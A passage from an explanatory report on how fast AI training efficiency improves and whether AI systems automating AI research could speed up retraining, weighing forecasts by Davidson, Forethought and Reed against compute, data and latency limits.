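capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* rises as methods improve. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models of one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

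The estimate is very sensitive to *k*. It is 5-fold a year using the value from the first Llama generation, 4-fold using the second, and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Sixfold yearly progress would also shorten the longest useful run from 8.6 months to 5.7, assuming hardware gets 1.35 times cheaper each year.

Kaplan likewise credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if a laboratory uses much of its compute for experiments to find better methods rather than for the final run.

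### A record on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun separates the effect of methods from that of hardware by keeping the hardware fixed. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), participants compete to train a language model as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100s. The target is a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, about the level of the smallest GPT-2. Participants can change almost anything about the model and the training method, but not the stream of training and test text.

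| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| October 2024 | 12 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds |
| October 2026, with a lookup table | 6.7 seconds |

Between the first record and early 2025, training became 15 times as fast, and the number of tokens it required fell by a factor of 14, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. The time per token therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the speedup came from learning more from each token. The Muon optimizer, developed during the competition, accounted for a factor of about 1.5.

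The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell by about 20 percent in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recounts. Most later improvements saved a percent or two each. From the start of the speedrun to the 39.9-second record, training became 68 times as fast in under two and a half years, or about sixfold a year. This rate agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate, but probably by coincidence, since the two come from very different models.

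The last entry in the table comes from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). While the H100s train the model, the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, build a table of which tokens follow which short sequences in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and other works that appear only a few times in that text, hints lower the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the gain comes from everyday phrases.

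This makes the record harder to interpret, because much of the system's knowledge is in the table instead of the parameters, and a lower loss from looking up a quotation may not help with other tasks. The recorded time of 6.7 seconds also excludes compiling the program, which took about five minutes in early 2025.

### Gains that depend on scale

Improvements found on a small model may help less on a large one. Jordan tested this by using the methods of October 2024 to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a language test for $233. The earlier version had cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same methods had made training about 3.5 times as fast. The two tests measure different things, but some of the gain seems to have been lost, and Jordan expects some of the tricks won't work at larger sizes.

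Other methods are worth more at large scale. Suppose that an old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the new one has a scaling exponent 1.2 times as large. To match the new method, the old one then needs

extra compute factor = (compute / 10¹⁹)^0.2

which is 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 16 at 10²⁵. If a developer raises compute 4.2-fold a year, this factor grows by a third every year, even though nobody has invented anything new. A researcher who compared successive models would record it as steady algorithmic progress.

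This may have happened on a large scale. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by adding and removing innovations one at a time in small models. Those innovations, together with others from the literature, could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement but combining the innovations produced only a 7.9-fold one.

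The largest innovation, the Transformer, gave a bigger advantage at larger scales. An LSTM, the leading kind of language model before it, needed 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the much larger runs of 2023 and could then account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer and the better split between parameters and data. Progress therefore looks fast and steady when the baseline is an LSTM, but most of it disappears if the baseline is an early Transformer.

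Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way. The extrapolation also provides little evidence about recent years. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists methods that DeepSeek-V3 and the first Kimi K2 used but the small-model experiments didn't test, including finer-grained mixtures of experts and compressed attention. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate assumes the same rate of progress at every scale. They point out that progress could be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check.

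The rate also depends on whose training is counted. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and the figure in its title is ten times that of Ho and colleagues. A developer who is catching up can train on the stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The later run then needs much less compute, but only because another company has already trained the stronger model.

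## Could AI systems retrain their successors ever faster?

AI systems could probably retrain their successors ever faster, up to a point. If they keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, each doubling of efficiency can halve the length of a training run. A 90-day run could shrink to days before chips or rollouts prevented further speedups. But faster retraining doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because research also needs real-world data and compute for experiments.

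*When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University policy center CSET, found that companies already use AI to speed up AI research, but that experts disagree on whether progress will accelerate or level off. Progress could accelerate even without new hardware if better AI systems find improvements faster and these lead to still better systems. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. But a better training method is of little use until someone has trained a model with it. If training always takes 90 days, even unlimited research talent can't produce more than about four generations of models a year.

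### Trading efficiency for time

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough analysis by Tom Davidson of Forethought, treats progress as a cycle with two steps, improving the software and retraining the model. To double the pace, both steps have to take half as long. Research speeds up as the AI systems doing it improve. Training speeds up only if the developer uses some of the efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. A method that is twice as efficient can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time.

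Davidson estimates very roughly that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of research doubles. One more doubling halves the length of the training run, so the whole cycle becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five.

Suppose that research for the first generation takes 270 days and training takes 90, and that each generation brings exactly six doublings, a 64-fold gain. The developer uses a factor of 32 for better models and a factor of 2 for shorter runs:

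| Generation | Research | Training | Total gain used for better models | Total gain used for shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 days | 90 days | 1 × | 1 × |
| 2 | 135 | 45 | 32 × | 2 × |
| 3 | 68 | 23 | 1,024 × | 4 × |
| 4 | 34 | 11 | 32,768 × | 8 × |
| 5 | 17 | 5.6 | 1 million × | 16 × |

These five generations take 698 days. If every training run took 90 days and the research times stayed the same, they would take 973 days, and each later generation would add at least 90 days.

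Each halving of a three-month training run uses up a doubling of efficiency, but the first halving saves 45 days and the fourth saves less than 6. Whether a shorter run is worth the lost efficiency depends on how fast methods improve. Sevilla and colleagues' formula gives the best length for a run as 1/*g*, where *g* is the rate of improvement. At recent rates, the best length is more than five months, so today's developers have little reason to shorten a three-month run. If software efficiency doubled every month, the best length would be 44 days. The best length halves each time the rate of improvement doubles, as Davidson assumes.

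### How much does retraining slow progress down?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this into a formula. If software has to double *N* times before the pace doubles, then

time for the next doubling = time for this doubling × 2^(−1/*N*)

and retraining changes *N* to *N* + 1. Adding up all the doublings gives

total time = time for the first doubling / (1 − 2^(−1/*N*))

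If the first doubling takes a month, the totals are:

| *N* | Without retraining | With retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 months | 3.4 months | 71% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 19% |

In reality, software would reach some limit before the end of that time, although the calculation, taken literally, implies that it would become infinitely good by then. Retraining matters most in the most extreme forecasts, where progress would otherwise speed up after every doubling or two.

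Davidson and Houlden also ran simulations with a limit on software and a wide range of assumptions. The chance that AI makes at least three years' worth of recent progress within one year was 57 percent with retraining and 56 percent without. The chance of at least ten years' worth was 19 percent with retraining and 17 percent without. Retraining can raise the chances rather than lower them because progress slows down over time in many of the simulations, and developers can then let training runs get longer again. The differences of one or two points could also be chance.

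### How short could a run get?

Davidson's rule works only if developers can divide a run finely enough to finish it in half the time. Otherwise, he notes, retraining could cause much longer delays. The limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for three-month runs allow a rough test of whether developers can divide runs that finely.

Suppose the developer keeps the same cluster. When efficiency doubles, the run takes half the compute and half the time. But the largest run that the cluster can handle efficiently shrinks to a quarter. In half the time, the chips get through half as many steps, and so half the data, which calls for a model half as large. The run therefore reaches the limit when

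length of run = 90 days × (compute of the first run / limit for a 90-day run)

For H100s, the limit is about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for high utilization and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for latency.

| Compute of the first 90-day run | Utilization falls below | Latency stops the rule at |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.5 days | 6 minutes |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 45 days | 1 hour |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 90 days or more | 11 hours |

Developers could shorten a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, to 11 hours before utilization fell. This estimate is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and newer chips with faster links would allow shorter runs. At the latency limit, halving the length of a run again would take two doublings of efficiency instead of one, because the developer would have to halve both the model and the data.

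Reinforcement learning would probably set a limit sooner. In the earlier example of 1,000 updates, waiting for rollouts took 23 days, or just under 3 days when the model could learn from slightly outdated ones. Halving the length of a 90-day run twice would bring it down to about 23 days, and halving it five times would bring it to just under 3. Beyond that, a better method shortens the run only if it needs fewer updates, shorter rollouts or less time per token. Developers who want models to handle longer tasks are making rollouts longer.

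### Updating a model instead of replacing it

Some improvements don't require a new model. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model take effect almost at once, and further reinforcement learning can improve an existing model a lot, as the gain from GPT-4o to o3 suggests. But a new architecture usually needs new parameters, and repeated updates risk making a model forget what it learned earlier unless developers replay old data.

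Davidson modeled continual updating in a spreadsheet. In the model, a company has just trained a system that can do all AI research, using 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days. From then on, half of that computing power goes to research and half to training the same system further with methods that keep improving. The system improves slowly at first because the new training is small compared with the original 100 days. After 60 days, its total training is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with the original methods, and after 200 days, to 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

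The table shows how many months pass in the spreadsheet before software improves without limit. The cases also differ in how fast software improves at the start.

| *N* | No retraining | Updating, first run of 30 days | Updating, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not tested | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, training makes the process two to three and a half times as long, compared with about 20 percent longer in the first analysis. The results differ because the first analysis assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, AI takes over suddenly, when runs still take months. The largest runs have been getting longer, which makes the spreadsheet's starting point more realistic for now. Davidson concludes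 that the process is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs get shorter beforehand or developers find large improvements that need no retraining.

### Experiments need compute too

All these calculations assume that research would accelerate if training took no time. In Davidson and Houlden's model, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast, because they get in one another's way and share a fixed amount of compute. Each doubling of software also makes the next one 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as hard to achieve. With these median values, progress speeds up by 3.5 percent per doubling and takes 20 doublings to become twice as fast, compared with five in Davidson's rough estimate. With slightly worse returns, progress would slow down instead. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of acceleration at about 60 percent.

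Economists have a formula for the case in which one input holds back another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute, labor and the pace of AI research are scaled to equal 1 today. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labor can raise the pace only to 2^(−1/ρ). Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, which would cap AI research at about six times its present pace. A ρ of −0.2 would cap it at 32 times.

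Forethought replies that estimates from factories are a poor guide because they come from places where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. AI researchers could also get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Forethought therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0. It still gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

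The reply about experiments needing less compute works only if small experiments reveal what works in large models. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to innovations that help more at larger scale, though they extrapolated from very small models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that if algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, the estimated returns to research would also halve, which could "very plausibly" prevent acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that the need for compute cuts the returns to about a third, which is also too low for acceleration. This dependence on compute threatens the forecasts more than retraining does, because retraining slows acceleration but can't by itself turn it into a slowdown.

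### The dispute over data

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems confined to a data center could automate AI research without becoming good at much else. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. He argues that models get good at what they can practice, and that for most work the training data describe the task but don't record anyone doing it. Training on them is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency (learning more from each example) doesn't help when the data contain no examples of the work being done.

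Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. AI researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated task resembled the real one, and tests are an unreliable substitute for real tasks. He reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Some information also doesn't exist until someone acts, such as what customers will pay for a product nobody has offered them yet.

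In September 2026, Forethought argued that trained models transfer poorly to new tasks but learning methods transfer well. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and the Transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. AI researchers could therefore develop a sample-efficient method on digital tasks, then apply it to real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would supply over 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

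Reed had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that without a varied set of real problems, nobody could tell which learning method was better. Forethought proposes testing whether a method developed on mathematics and programming also works on very different digital tasks, such as accounting software or a complex game, and then on a few real tasks. The test is sensible, but passing it would require a large advance. By Forethought's figures, today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime, and Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people.

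A lack of data could also slow AI research itself. Forethought thinks it might significantly delay the point at which AI can do this research on its own, but expects less trouble after that, because AI companies can watch their own research and build training tasks from it. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed is more doubtful, pointing out that this research includes judging which ideas are promising, running enormous clusters and making chips, and that much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds reinforcement learning tasks for AI laboratories, says there are too few experts to design them, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

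Forethought accepts that data problems would also slow the software explosion once it had begun. Models would have to learn new methods without the millions of human-written explanations and programs from which they learned the old ones. Once AI systems surpass the best human experts, they would also have to create better examples than any person could give them. But Forethought argues that these problems would slow every stage by the same proportion. If two successive advances would have taken four months and one month, they might instead take six months and one and a half, so the second would still be faster. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the process more than twice as long.

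That argument depends on whether the delay multiplies the length of every stage by 1.5, which leaves the acceleration intact, or adds a fixed wait, which limits it. If each advance required two months of new recordings, the same two stages would take six months and three months, and no later stage could take less than two. Reed's objection is therefore strongest where the wait can't shrink, as in jobs whose results take months to appear. Self-driving cars faced a similar limit, because safety restricted how quickly developers could try out each new version on the road. Davidson points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible but not how soon a machine will manage it.

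### Thinking faster and learning faster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes an example from his 2014 book, in which a simulated brain running 10,000 times as fast as a biological one would read a book in a few seconds, write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and see a dropped teacup take hours to fall.

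Speed of this kind helps even when a task can't be split up. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. One person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one person would.

Physical events, such as a teacup falling to the floor, take just as long however fast a mind thinks. At 10,000 times human speed, a laboratory test that takes a day would seem to last 27 years, and the mind would know nothing more about the result until the test ended. The writer Kevin Kelly, cited in *Superintelligence 6*, doubted for this reason that faster thought would speed up progress very much. Sandberg (2018) similarly argues in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that decisions can't sensibly be made before the information they depend on arrives. Faster sensors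 don't solve this, because a camera that takes pictures twice as often collects half as much light for each one, which makes the pictures noisier.

How much a mind gains from thinking faster depends on where its evidence comes from. A mathematician can work out a proof without waiting for results from the outside world. In debugging, running a program faster exposes its internal errors sooner, but Sandberg notes that rare failures can still take a long time to appear if the program has to interact with people or machines.

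Suppose a project needs 30 laboratory tests in a row, each taking a day and followed by a day of thought, for a total of 60 days. If the thinking were 10,000 times faster, it would take about four minutes in total, but the project would still take 30 days because of the tests. Faster thought could save more time by making the tests more informative. If a month of planning before each test reduced the number needed from 30 to 10, the project would take just over 10 days, because at that speed a month of planning takes about four minutes.
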